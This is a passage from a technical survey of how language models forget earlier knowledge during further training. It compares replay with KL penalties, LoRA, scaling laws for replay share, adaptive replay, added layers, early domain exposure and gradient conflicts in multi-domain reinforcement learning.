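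These experiments don't support a single rate of forgetting that a developer could apply to the next model. After training on the same four areas of mathematics, one model lost 55 points on GSM8K and another of the same size lost 21. One model, trained next on the same domain each time, kept either most of its gain in a skill or less than half, depending on how it had learnt the skill. The published figures can't be averaged, because some measure the fall from a peak, some the change from the base model and some the share of questions that went wrong.

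The Coder results are the closest guide for large general models, since they come from continued pretraining at up to 32 billion parameters. They suggest that a model loses around a tenth of its earlier correct answers, partly offset by gains, and does not collapse. But the mathematics model of the same family lost twice as large a share, so even within one family the loss has to be measured for each added domain, preferably with several saved copies of the model and more than one way of asking the questions.

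## Forgetting with and without spare capacity: the replay experiments of 2026

How much a model forgets depends on its spare capacity, whether later training includes any text from earlier training, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Marek and colleagues varied these three factors separately, mostly in models small enough to reach their capacity.

### A penalty for changed predictions

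Their training objective has two parts:

*L* = *L_new* + *λ* · *L_replay*

*L_new* is the next-token loss on the new text, *L_replay* is a loss on old text, and *λ* sets how much the old text counts. For *L_replay* they tried the next-token loss and also the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy saved before the new training. If the frozen copy gives a possible next token the probability *p_old* and the model now gives it *p_new*, the divergence at that position is the sum, over all tokens, of

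*p_old* · ln(*p_old*/*p_new*)

Suppose that after "Aspirin thins the" the frozen copy gave "blood" a probability of 0.9 and one other word the remaining 0.1. If the model now gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or 0.23. If the probabilities haven't changed, the penalty is zero. The KL penalty rewards the model only for predicting the old text as before, not for learning more about it.

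People who adapt an open-weight model usually don't have its pretraining data, so Marek and colleagues also tried replaying text sampled from the frozen copy. This text resembles the pretraining data because pretraining teaches a model to give each text roughly the probability it has in that data.

On such text, the two versions of *L_replay* have the same effect on average. If the frozen copy generates a text *x* with probability *p_old*(*x*), the divergence is the average of ln *p_old*(*x*) − ln *p_new*(*x*) over many such texts. Training can't change the first term, so reducing the divergence means reducing the average of −ln *p_new*(*x*), which is the next-token loss. The KL version is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, not just the sampled one.

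Facts that the model never learnt won't appear in its samples, but it can't forget those. Rare facts that it has learnt are a greater concern, because a limited sample may contain none of them.

### From arithmetic to Verilog

The simplest test used a model with 2 million parameters and four tasks on three-digit numbers: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1,000. The model learnt the tasks one at a time. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When it also trained on examples of the earlier tasks generated by a frozen copy of itself, it forgot nothing.

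Marek and colleagues then pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and trained it further on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, in several passes. Ordinary training improved its mathematics but made it worse on web text. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, whether the replayed text was real or generated. Next-token replay did only slightly worse.

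Sampling pretraining-like text is harder with models tuned to follow instructions, because their later training teaches them to answer users. But when Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, it produced such text, including the start of a clinical trial report, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. They used these samples while training the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

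Ordinary training lowered the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty prevented almost all of this loss, both with the model's own samples and with text from the training data of OLMo 3, another open model. But next-token replay of the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. This may be because the next-token loss made Llama learn the OLMo text as a second new domain, while the KL penalty only kept its predictions close to what they were before training. Developers who replay substitute data may therefore get much less protection than they expect.

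### A model with no room left

To see what happens when capacity runs out, Marek and colleagues first trained models with 6 million parameters on mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving. No mixture produced a low loss in both languages, and the order of training can't explain this because the two languages were mixed together.

They then pretrained one model on 20 tokens per parameter, about 120 million tokens in total, and another on 17,000 per parameter, about 100 billion in total. They continued training both on Spanish, with KL penalties of various strengths *λ*. The briefly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the model trained on more tokens was saturated and could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. For the saturated model, changing *λ* only shifted the balance between the two languages.

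The briefly trained model also had less English to lose, so this comparison is not entirely fair. To control for this, Marek and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, then trained each until it reached a set loss in Spanish. The larger models forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the Spanish target, but forgetting was severe. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach it in 100 passes through the data.

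In a similar series of experiments with web text and mathematics, replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Most of the forgetting in models with spare capacity therefore comes from leaving the old text out of the loss, and a larger model only partly compensates for this.

### Slow steps or replay

Lower learning rates also reduce forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-parameter models to the same English loss, then trained them to the same Spanish loss at different learning rates. Models trained at lower rates forgot less English, but halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps needed and eventually stopped reducing forgetting.

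Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same effect in four one-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on dialogues. At the same training loss, runs with higher learning rates had lower scores on six general tests. A longer step changes the model's internal representations roughly in proportion to its length, but reduces the loss less per unit of length. Many short steps can therefore reach the same loss with less change to what the model had already learned.

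Replay removes the trade-off between training speed and retention. When Marek and colleagues put old and new sequences in the same batch, the model could train at a high learning rate with little forgetting, and it reached the target loss in far less time. Large updates still change the model a great deal, but the loss now penalises changes that make the model worse on the old text.

### Does LoRA forget less?

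LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small added set. For each weight matrix, the added weights form two thin matrices, which are multiplied to produce a correction. The width of these thin matrices, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be.

Developers have often expected LoRA to protect old knowledge. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, a model's average general score was 0.617 with LoRA and 0.545 with full training. For mathematics, the scores were almost equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), however, low-rank LoRA forgot more than full training over a sequence of six tasks. In Marek and colleagues' experiment with the 205-million-parameter model, LoRA learnt less and forgot more. But they used the same low learning rate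 for every method, and that rate may not suit LoRA.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, explain much of the disagreement. The 2024 comparison that favoured LoRA ran each method at the learning rate where it learnt best. Liu and colleagues did the same and also found that LoRA forgot less. But when they tried many learning rates on GPT-2, for every saved LoRA model they found a fully trained one that had learnt at least as much and forgotten less. Full training also gave the better trade-off for Llama-2-7B on mathematics. These results hold when fine-tuning uses the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) as pretraining. LoRA still saves memory, but full training at a lower learning rate protects old knowledge at least as well.

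### How much old text is enough?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how forgetting depends on the amount of replay. At Apple, they trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 domains, in 1,500 runs. The domain texts had 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and up to 5% of the training mixture came from the pretraining data. They stopped counting each run at its lowest loss on unseen domain text. The general loss after this training was close to

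*L_0* + *A* · *D*^*β*/((1 + *B* · *p*) · *N*)^*α* + *E*

*L_0* is the general loss before the training, *D* is the number of distinct domain tokens, *N* is the number of parameters and *p* is the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted for each domain. Forgetting grows with the amount of domain text and shrinks with model size. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + *B* · *p* times larger.

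For 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the fitted constants give these rises in general loss:

| Parameters | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

About 0.06 of each figure is the constant *E*, which replay can't remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

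They conclude that mixing in 1% pretraining data is enough to prevent forgetting, with almost no loss of performance in the domain. In one run this came to about 600,000 tokens. By their constants, though, the benefit varies a lot between domains. Leaving *E* aside, 1% replay reduces forgetting about 28-fold for mathematics exercises, which are very unlike web text, but only 2.7-fold for legal texts.

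The mixture laws for continued pretraining suggest much larger shares of general text. *CMR Scaling Law* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the critical mixture ratio as the largest share of domain text that lowers the domain loss without raising the general loss beyond a small tolerance. For 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining on finance, the estimated ratio was 29.8% for a model with 460 million parameters and 34.9% for one with 940 million. For academic papers, which were more common than financial text in the pretraining data, the smaller model's ratio was 36.7%. About two thirds of the training text therefore had to be general.

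These results are broadly compatible with the Apple figure. Apple's runs were short and used at most 30 million distinct domain tokens, and the 1% rule allows some rise in general loss. The finance runs were much longer and allowed almost no rise. Gu, Yang and colleagues suggest that larger models tolerate more domain text because they have more capacity. That explanation fits the trend, but they didn't measure how much the models had stored.

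*D-CPT Law* (2024) similarly predicts general and domain loss from model size, number of tokens and mixing ratio, so a developer can choose the ratio after a few low-compute training runs. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rule for choosing it. The developer limits the relative rise in general loss, for example to 2%, and picks the ratio with the lowest domain loss within that limit.

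The choice of old text matters as well as the amount. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), 10% replay preserved much of the models' earlier factual knowledge. The models forgot noticeably less when the same number of replayed tokens covered a wide range of facts. Bethune and colleagues also found that repeating a small stock of old text too often made replay less effective. A developer who wants a model to keep an earlier specialism should therefore include text from that specialism in the replay.

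Replay can also improve performance on the new domain. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens from a new domain. With the best share of general text, the models did as well as they would have with 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code. Replay also improved Llama 3.1 8B's score on questions in Basque by 2 percentage points. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found a related benefit in pretraining from scratch. When they mixed scarce domain text with plenty of general text, models of up to 805 million parameters could train on the domain text 15–20 times before repetition did harm. Developers usually allow only about four passes when all of the text is repeated.

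### Replay chosen during training

A fixed share of replay is wasteful if the model forgets some things and not others. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a pool of old and new texts for each batch and trains on the higher-scoring half. A new text's score is the model's current loss on it minus the loss of a specialist copy trained only on the domain, which estimates how much the model still has to learn from the text. An old text's score is the current loss minus the original model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten.

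At the start, all the old texts have a score of zero, and the model trains almost entirely on the new domain. Replay increases as the model begins to forget, and it reached 19–32% of the batch towards the end. In the German runs of a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, general web text was replayed at up to 2.1 times its share of the replay pool, while mathematics textbooks, which the model forgot less, were replayed at less than their share.

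When the same model trained on legal text, its general loss rose by 0.071 with this method, against 0.125 with a fixed 10% of replay, for equal progress in law. Its average score on general tasks fell by 4.9 points, against 6.7 with fixed replay. Part of this advantage could come from using more than 10% replay. But in a separate test, the model also forgot less with this method than with fixed replay at the same average share, so the timing and choice of texts helped too. The method requires extra work, since the developer must first train the specialist and then score twice as many texts as the model trains on.

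Batches chosen for a smaller model can be reused to train a larger one. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches chosen for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and used them to train a 35-billion-parameter model on German. The larger model's general loss rose by 0.024, compared with 0.483 without replay. A fixed replay share of 32% did almost as well, with a rise of 0.027, so adaptive replay mainly avoids the need to search for the right share.

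### Adding layers

If a model has no spare capacity, replay can protect old knowledge only by reducing how much new knowledge the model learns. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) add capacity instead in *ADEPT*. They remove each layer, one at a time, and measure how much the loss on general text rises. The early layers usually matter most. They then copy the layers that matter least and set the copies' output weights to zero, so the enlarged model at first behaves exactly like the original.

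Further training changes only the added layers, about 15% of the parameters. Within them, each group of weights has its own learning rate:

rate = 2 · (1 − *I*) · base rate

*I* is the group's estimated importance for general text, so the most important groups change most slowly. The method recalculates *I* periodically during training.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with other ways of training on medical text, using MMLU for general knowledge and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

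| Training | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-8B, MedQA | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76.9 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| All parameters | 74.1 | 67.2 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| All parameters, with replay | 74.5 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 59.1 |
| ADEPT | 76.8 | 69.2 | 65.2 | 61.2 |

ADEPT kept nearly all of the general score and gained most in medicine. That doesn't prove the original models lacked spare capacity, because freezing the old weights protects them whether or not the model needs more. If a shortage of capacity caused the forgetting, the loss should have shrunk as the models grew, but full training lowered MMLU by 3.1 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 3.7 in the 4-billion one and 2.9 in the 8-billion one.

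Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the added layers by leaving them out. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the MMLU score fell from 62.8 to 57.3 and the MedQA score from 50.8 to 47.3. However, all five scores match their LoRA scores to two decimal places, so one set was probably copied by mistake. A better test would train all the parameters of the enlarged model, which would have the extra capacity but not the protection of frozen weights.

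Replay may have had a weak effect in the table because the replayed text was a substitute for the original pretraining data of Qwen3 and Llama 3, which isn't public. The Verilog experiment suggests that substitutes protect poorly against forgetting without a KL penalty.

### Are large models full?

Marek and colleagues note that some small models built to be cheap to run have trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the 17,000 that saturated their own 6-million-parameter model. Larger models usually train on far fewer tokens per parameter, such as about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B and about 37 for Llama 3.1 405B. But this ratio doesn't measure how many bits a model has stored, since much of the text repeats information the model has already stored. Marek and colleagues used model size and pretraining loss as proxies for spare capacity, and most of their models had 46 million parameters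 or fewer.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence from a larger model in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens was the better base model, but after fine-tuning it scored 2–3% lower on several tests than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion. They did not find this decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the decline starts at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens to show it, so its absence at 3 trillion is weak evidence about longer training.

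A shortage of capacity could explain the decline, but so could a change in how the parameters store knowledge. Springer and colleagues added equally strong random noise to the weights of small models, and it did more damage to those pretrained for longer. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found larger gradients in overtrained models during a second stage of pretraining, another sign that they are more sensitive to changes in their weights.

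Rofin and colleagues trace this sensitivity to the end of pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, both sensitivity and later forgetting stayed flat for most of pretraining and jumped when the rate began to fall. If the model had been gradually running out of capacity, both should have risen gradually. But the falling rate can't be the only cause, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all of their small models, and the ones with longer pretraining were still more sensitive. Marek and colleagues' own results also suggest that capacity isn't the only factor, since models of the same size and with the same English loss forgot less if they had been pretrained at a higher learning rate.

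The German experiment of Thede and colleagues is the most informative for large general models. Without replay, the 35-billion-parameter model forgot slightly more general text than the 9-billion one. With replay it forgot almost none, and its loss on German was also slightly lower, so it had room for both. Replay protected its abilities less completely, as its average score on general tasks still fell by about 5 points, compared with 9 without replay. The replayed text came from another model's training data and may not have covered everything the tests required. The experiment also added only German, which was probably not wholly new to the model. Nobody has yet tested the limits of a model this size by adding one specialised field after another until replay stops working.

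## Domain data from the start or only at the end

A developer who controls pretraining can mix the domain text into the general text from the start, instead of replaying general text later. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls this specialised pretraining and argues that it works better than saving the domain text for the end. DatologyAI sells data curation and would benefit if more customers pretrained their own models, so the related university experiments are a useful check on its conclusions.

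### Thirty-three passes through a small corpus

The DatologyAI researchers pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Between 0 and 5% of the tokens came from one specialised corpus of about 300 million tokens, and the rest came from Dolma, a general collection. The specialised corpora were ChemPile (chemistry lessons and problems), MusicPile (largely tunes written as text) and ProofPile (mathematical proofs). They then fine-tuned each model on its specialised corpus alone until the loss on unseen text from that domain stopped falling.

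Pretraining has to repeat such a small corpus. If *T* is the number of pretraining tokens, *δ* the share from the domain and |*D*| the size of the corpus, the number of passes is

*E* = *T* · *δ*/|*D*|

When domain text makes up 5% of 200 billion pretraining tokens, training makes about 33 passes over a 300-million-token corpus. At 1%, it makes about 7. Fine-tuning could repeat the corpus for as long as that helped, so the models without early domain text also had enough passes.

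The table compares the best models that saw domain data early with those that first saw it in fine-tuning. The last column shows how much of the smaller model's gap to a 3-billion-parameter model early exposure closed. The larger model had no early exposure.

| Domain | Reduction in domain loss | Pretraining tokens needed for the same loss | Gap to the larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |
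| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |

The reductions in loss are small. Cutting a loss of 1.5 by 2% lowers perplexity by about 3%. The savings in tokens look much larger, as with Apple's split models.

On proofs, the smaller model did better than one three times its size, but the extra size made little difference there. Tripling the parameters lowered the loss by about 3.5% in chemistry and 2.5% in music but only 1.1% in proofs (comparing the first and last columns of figures), so the gap was easy to close. The larger model had also trained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas a company that fine-tunes an open model usually starts from one trained on trillions. The study doesn't compare the smaller model with such a model. DatologyAI estimates that the specialised small model becomes cheaper overall once it has processed about a trillion tokens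 in use, but this assumes that the alternative is the same 3-billion-parameter model.

After 200 billion tokens of pretraining, early exposure also raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to 4 points on MusicTheoryBench. Both tests gave four options per question. Models with a 2% share of domain data did better in most of the other comparisons too, which included general chemistry. Each score is the best from several fine-tuning runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

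Including up to 5% chemistry data in pretraining hardly changed the pretraining loss on Dolma, a corpus of general text, although 10% raised it noticeably. After fine-tuning, the more chemistry a model had seen in pretraining, the lower its loss on both chemistry and general text.

### Why the repeated text does less harm early on

A model that has already learnt much of a domain needs less fine-tuning. Its parameters change less, so it forgets less.

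General text also protects against overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't help it predict new text from the same domain. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, but its loss on unseen text stops falling or rises. In fine-tuning, which used only domain text, overfitting began after about five passes through the corpus. In pretraining, where domain text was a small part of each batch, the model could make many more passes before its loss on unseen text rose. The model pretrained with 5% music had already made 33 passes through the music when fine-tuning began, but it still overfitted less during fine-tuning than the model that first saw the music then.

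If early exposure works by supplying what the general text lacks, it should help most in domains least like that text. The researchers tested this with translation from English to Japanese. They pretrained models with 160 million parameters on English and Japanese web pages, with or without translated sentence pairs, and then fine-tuned them all on these pairs. Including the pairs in pretraining lowered the loss by about 2% when 10% of the web pages were Japanese, and by about 5% when only 0.1% were.

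Kotha and Liang found the opposite pattern across three domains. In their replay experiments with 4 million tokens of domain text, they also varied how much of it the models saw early. The figures show how many times as much domain text the models would have needed, with neither replay nor early exposure, to reach the same loss:

| Domain | Best replay, all domain text late | Best combination of replay and early text |
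|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Code was the furthest from the general text, which had been filtered to remove code, and it gained nothing from early exposure. Instructions were the closest and gained the most. The corpus was 75 times smaller than DatologyAI's, which may explain why the results disagree, but distance from web text is not enough to predict the benefit.

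Kotha and Liang also found that part of the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning comes from its learning-rate schedule rather than from when the domain text arrives. Models used the domain text 2.8 to 9.9 times as efficiently when the learning rate followed one continuous schedule, with its final fall saved for that text, instead of rising again for fine-tuning. DatologyAI's main comparison restarts training for fine-tuning, so a better method of late training might reduce the advantage of early exposure.

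In DatologyAI's music experiment, replay alone didn't remove the advantage of early exposure. Mixing 10% general text into fine-tuning helped the model without early exposure, but that model still did much worse than the one with early exposure and no replay. Raising the share to 20% slowed overfitting further but didn't close the gap. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, replay became less useful once the model had seen some domain data early, and it no longer helped when three quarters of the code was in the first stage.

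### Protection that appears only later

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether early exposure to a domain still helps after a model that has learnt it trains on another. They trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages, which in one series were general web text, then music, then chemistry. Some models also saw up to one full pass of the music corpus during the first stage.

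Music training in the second stage continued until it stopped helping, and by then early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music. Its benefit became clear only after the chemistry stage, when the models with early exposure had kept more of what they had learnt about music.

The models with early exposure had seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran another experiment in which every model saw each piece of music text once. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the lowest music loss right after that stage. But after the chemistry stage, the models that had seen some of the music in pretraining retained the most music knowledge, so the timing mattered as well as the amount. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, a 2026 workshop paper that appears to come from the same project, reports that making domain text a few per cent of the pretraining mixture is enough to reduce this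 forgetting.

Adding 1% replay to the second stage further improved retention in the smaller models but had little effect in the 1-billion-parameter ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped at both sizes. Early exposure helped less reliably with instructions than with music. At 1 billion parameters, it improved the trade-off between retaining instructions and learning the next domain for one instruction set, but not noticeably for another.

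Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, whose pretraining they couldn't change. They trained the instruction-trained version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became on 50,000 of its earlier instruction examples. It forgot about a quarter as much on examples that the base model had found easy to predict, even when they compared examples on which the instruction-trained model had the same loss. This agrees with the controlled experiments, though the easily predicted examples may also have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

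The explanation uses a two-layer linear network. Each feature that the network can learn has a strength *s* = *u* · *v*, where *u* is a weight in one layer and *v* a weight in the other. A training step changes *u* in proportion to *v*, and *v* in proportion to *u*. If both are zero, neither can change, so the network can't learn the feature in that stage, however useful it would be.

Some features in this model matter only for music. General text doesn't activate them, so pretraining on general text alone leaves them at zero. Later training on music can then reduce the loss only by changing features that general text also activates. Training on chemistry after that changes the same features again, which makes the model forget music.

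Now suppose a share *α* of the pretraining text is music. A music feature with true strength *β* then has effective strength *α* · *β* in the mixture. The network learns strong features first, so it acquires this one if *α* · *β* is above a threshold. A small share can be enough if *β* is large. The second stage can then build on the feature, and chemistry training leaves it unchanged because chemistry doesn't activate it. On this account, forgetting is interference in shared features, and early exposure reduces it without adding capacity.

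The account depends on the third domain not using the features specific to the second. That is plausible for chemistry after music, but much less so for pharmacology after chemistry. The experiments did not systematically vary how much the domains overlap. Aditi Raghunathan co-wrote both the paper by Feng and colleagues and the DatologyAI study, so the agreement between them is not fully independent.

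### When more passes start to hurt

Even in pretraining, a model eventually overfits. The DatologyAI researchers describe this with a formula for the loss on unseen domain text after *T* tokens of pretraining:

*L* = *A* · *T*^(−*a*) + *C* + *G* · *T*^*g*

The first two terms give the loss on the training text, which falls towards *C*. The last term is the gap between training text and unseen text, which grows with repetition. All the constants except *A* depend on the domain's share of the mixture. Setting the slope of the formula to zero gives the point at which further training begins to hurt:

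*T_turn* = (*a* · *A*/(*g* · *G*))^(1/(*a* + *g*))

With a larger share, the model learns the domain sooner, but the loss also starts to rise sooner. A 10% share of music was best for runs shorter than 30 billion tokens, but the loss began to rise between 50 and 70 billion, after 17 to 23 passes over the music data. At 200 billion tokens, the best shares were between 2% and 5%, and beyond 240 billion, 2% was best. Even when fitted only to shares of up to 5%, the formula predicted that the loss in the 10% run would start to rise at about 70 billion tokens.

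Small corpora reach the limit much faster. With only 3 million tokens of music, a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token training run repeats the corpus 67 times, and early exposure in a run that long could make the final model worse. With 30 million tokens, it was better to wait and add a 1% share during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining. DatologyAI's advice to include domain text as early as possible therefore applies to corpora of hundreds of millions of tokens.

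Sedova and colleagues at Apple, who found that scarce text can be useful for 15–20 passes in a mixture, offer another way to choose the share. They ran more than 2,000 training runs and converted each mixture into an effective number of tokens:

*D_eff* = (1 − *h*) · *D_total* + *τ* · *D_target* · (1 + *r_1* · (1 − e^(−(*r* − 1)/*r_1*)))

Here *h* is the domain's share, *D_total* the length of training, *D_target* the size of the domain corpus and *r* the number of passes. The constant *τ* is the value of a domain token relative to a general one. Another constant, *r_1*, determines how quickly repeated domain text loses value, while general tokens always count in full. If *r_1* were 10, for example, 20 passes would be worth 9.5 passes of new text, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11.

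The predicted loss on the domain is

*L* = *E_0* + *A*/*D_eff*^*α* + *γ* · *h*

where *E_0*, *A*, *α* and *γ* are fitted constants, and the last term is a penalty for a large domain share. A developer chooses the *h* that makes *L* smallest. In tests, following this choice wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture. A formula that treated repeated text as new wasted 88%. But for a fixed share, Apple's formula always predicts that further training will lower the loss, so unlike DatologyAI's it can't show when overfitting begins.

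Sedova and colleagues also tried reducing repetition by filtering text less strictly. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% of web pages by quality and 2.80 with the top 1%, which had to be repeated far more often. For a specialised domain, adding related papers or textbooks may likewise be better than repeating a narrow collection more times.

The best number of passes also changes with model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, used domain corpora of 100 million tokens, which supplied 80% of the training text. For mathematical text, 16 passes were better than 8 in a model with 50 million parameters. In a model with 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 passes did in all 12 paired runs, with half the training.

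However, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that larger models could use slightly more passes over the domain data when total training grew in proportion to model size. When the amount of training was fixed, they also saw the best number of passes fall as models got larger. A small test model is therefore a safer guide if it trains on as many tokens per parameter as the large one will.

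Their best numbers of passes were much lower than Apple's, at 3–4 for medicine and Wikipedia, 4–5 for code and 5–6 for mathematics. A single pass through the domain corpus made up 2.5–10% of the training tokens in these runs but 0.15% in DatologyAI's, where it therefore took many passes for domain data to make up much of the training. This probably explains some of the difference.

### Several scarce domains at once

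Each DatologyAI model received only one specialised corpus, so the study doesn't show that chemistry, music and proofs can all be added to one model with the same gains. Ten domains at 5% each would take up half of the pretraining text, and a single domain at 10% was enough to harm general performance. Smaller shares would leave more general text, but some rare facts might fall below the minimum ratio at which a model learns them. Li and colleagues also repeated only one domain per run.

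Sedova and colleagues tested two scarce domains together, Wikipedia and scientific papers, in a 101-million-parameter model trained mostly on general web text. They used their formula to choose the number of passes over each domain's data as if the other domain were absent, which gave 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers. This worked better than any mixture they tried in which the domains' shares were proportional to their sizes. A developer may therefore be able to plan each domain separately instead of testing every combination.

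The joint model still had a higher average loss than two separate models, each trained on general text and one of the domains. Limited capacity is a likely reason in such a small model, but interference would produce the same result. The two separate models also had twice as many parameters in total.

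## Reinforcement learning on several domains at once

Developers usually use reinforcement learning after pretraining, to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. Researchers can study interference more closely at this stage, because they can measure the direction in which training on each domain moves the parameters and can later reverse some of the changes.

The model writes several answers to each question, and a program or a second model scores them. In GRPO, a widely used method, an answer's advantage is its score minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the right answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of each answer more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. For mathematics, a program checks the final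 answer. For code it runs tests, and for chat a second model rates the reply. These scores reward different habits. Cai, Liang and colleagues found in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) that training on mathematics usually makes a model's choice of the next token more predictable, while training on chat makes it more varied. The two domains may therefore push a shared parameter in opposite directions.

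A domain's gradient is a list with one number per parameter, and it points in the direction in which that domain's score would rise fastest. To compare two gradients *g* and *h*, researchers calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(*g*, *h*) = (*g* · *h*)/(|*g*| · |*h*|)

The cosine similarity between two domains' gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For example, if a model with two parameters has a mathematics gradient of (3, 4), a code gradient of (4, 3) gives a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, so a step that helps one domain helps the other. A chat gradient of (0, −5) gives −20/25, or −0.8, which is a conflict. A gradient of (4, −3) gives 0, although it has the same sign as the mathematics gradient for the first parameter and the opposite sign for the second. Real gradients have billions of components, so the cosine can be near zero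 even when the domains conflict on many individual parameters.

### Harm through shared pathways

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) found such a case in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They trained it on code, then mathematics, then graduate-level questions from many subjects, and finally creative writing. They also trained a specialist model for each domain and a joint model on all four.

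| Training | Mathematics | Code | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 |
| Four separate specialists, each on its own domain | 66.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 |
| Code | 59.6 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 82.4 |
| Then mathematics | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| Then questions | 59.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Then writing | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 |
| All four together | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 |

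Training on one domain can improve performance on another, since training on code alone raised the mathematics score by 16 points. But the question stage then removed almost everything the mathematics stage had added.

This was hard to predict from the gradients. During joint training, the cosine similarity between the mathematics and question gradients stayed close to zero for the model as a whole. The gradients consistently conflicted in some attention and MLP blocks and consistently agreed in others, but the values were small there too.

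Ding and colleagues also checked whether training on different domains had changed the same parts of the network. Each specialist's training left 77–89% of the parameters practically unchanged. For each specialist, they picked the 10% of MLP neurons in every layer that had changed most. They then compared each pair of specialists by dividing the number of neurons in both groups by the number in either. The result was below 0.19 for every pair. They call this a weak overlap, but two groups chosen at random would score only about 0.05, so training on some domains may still have changed the same neurons more often than chance would predict.

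The domains overlapped much more in the neurons they use most than in the neurons that training changed most. When the researchers compared the most active tenth of neurons for each domain, mathematics and question answering had an overlap score of 0.515, which means that they shared about two thirds of those neurons. Training on question answering can therefore disturb a mathematical calculation by changing a neuron that the calculation uses, even if training on mathematics never changed that neuron. Creative writing scored below 0.3 with every other domain.

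Whether such a change helps or harms depends on its direction. In the neurons that both domains in a pair changed strongly, training on code and training on mathematics moved the weights in similar directions throughout the network. Training on mathematics and training on questions moved them in opposing directions in layers 3–6 and in similar directions in layers 14–21.

Curvature gives another reason why gradients can miss the harm. If later training moves one parameter by *δ*, the loss on the earlier domain changes by

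*g* · *δ* + ½ · *c* · *δ*²

where *g* is the slope of that loss and *c* is its average curvature along the way. After thorough training on mathematics, *g* is close to zero, so the second term can decide the outcome. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if *c* is 1, but by 0.5 if *c* is 100. Small changes can thus do a lot of damage in a few sensitive directions.

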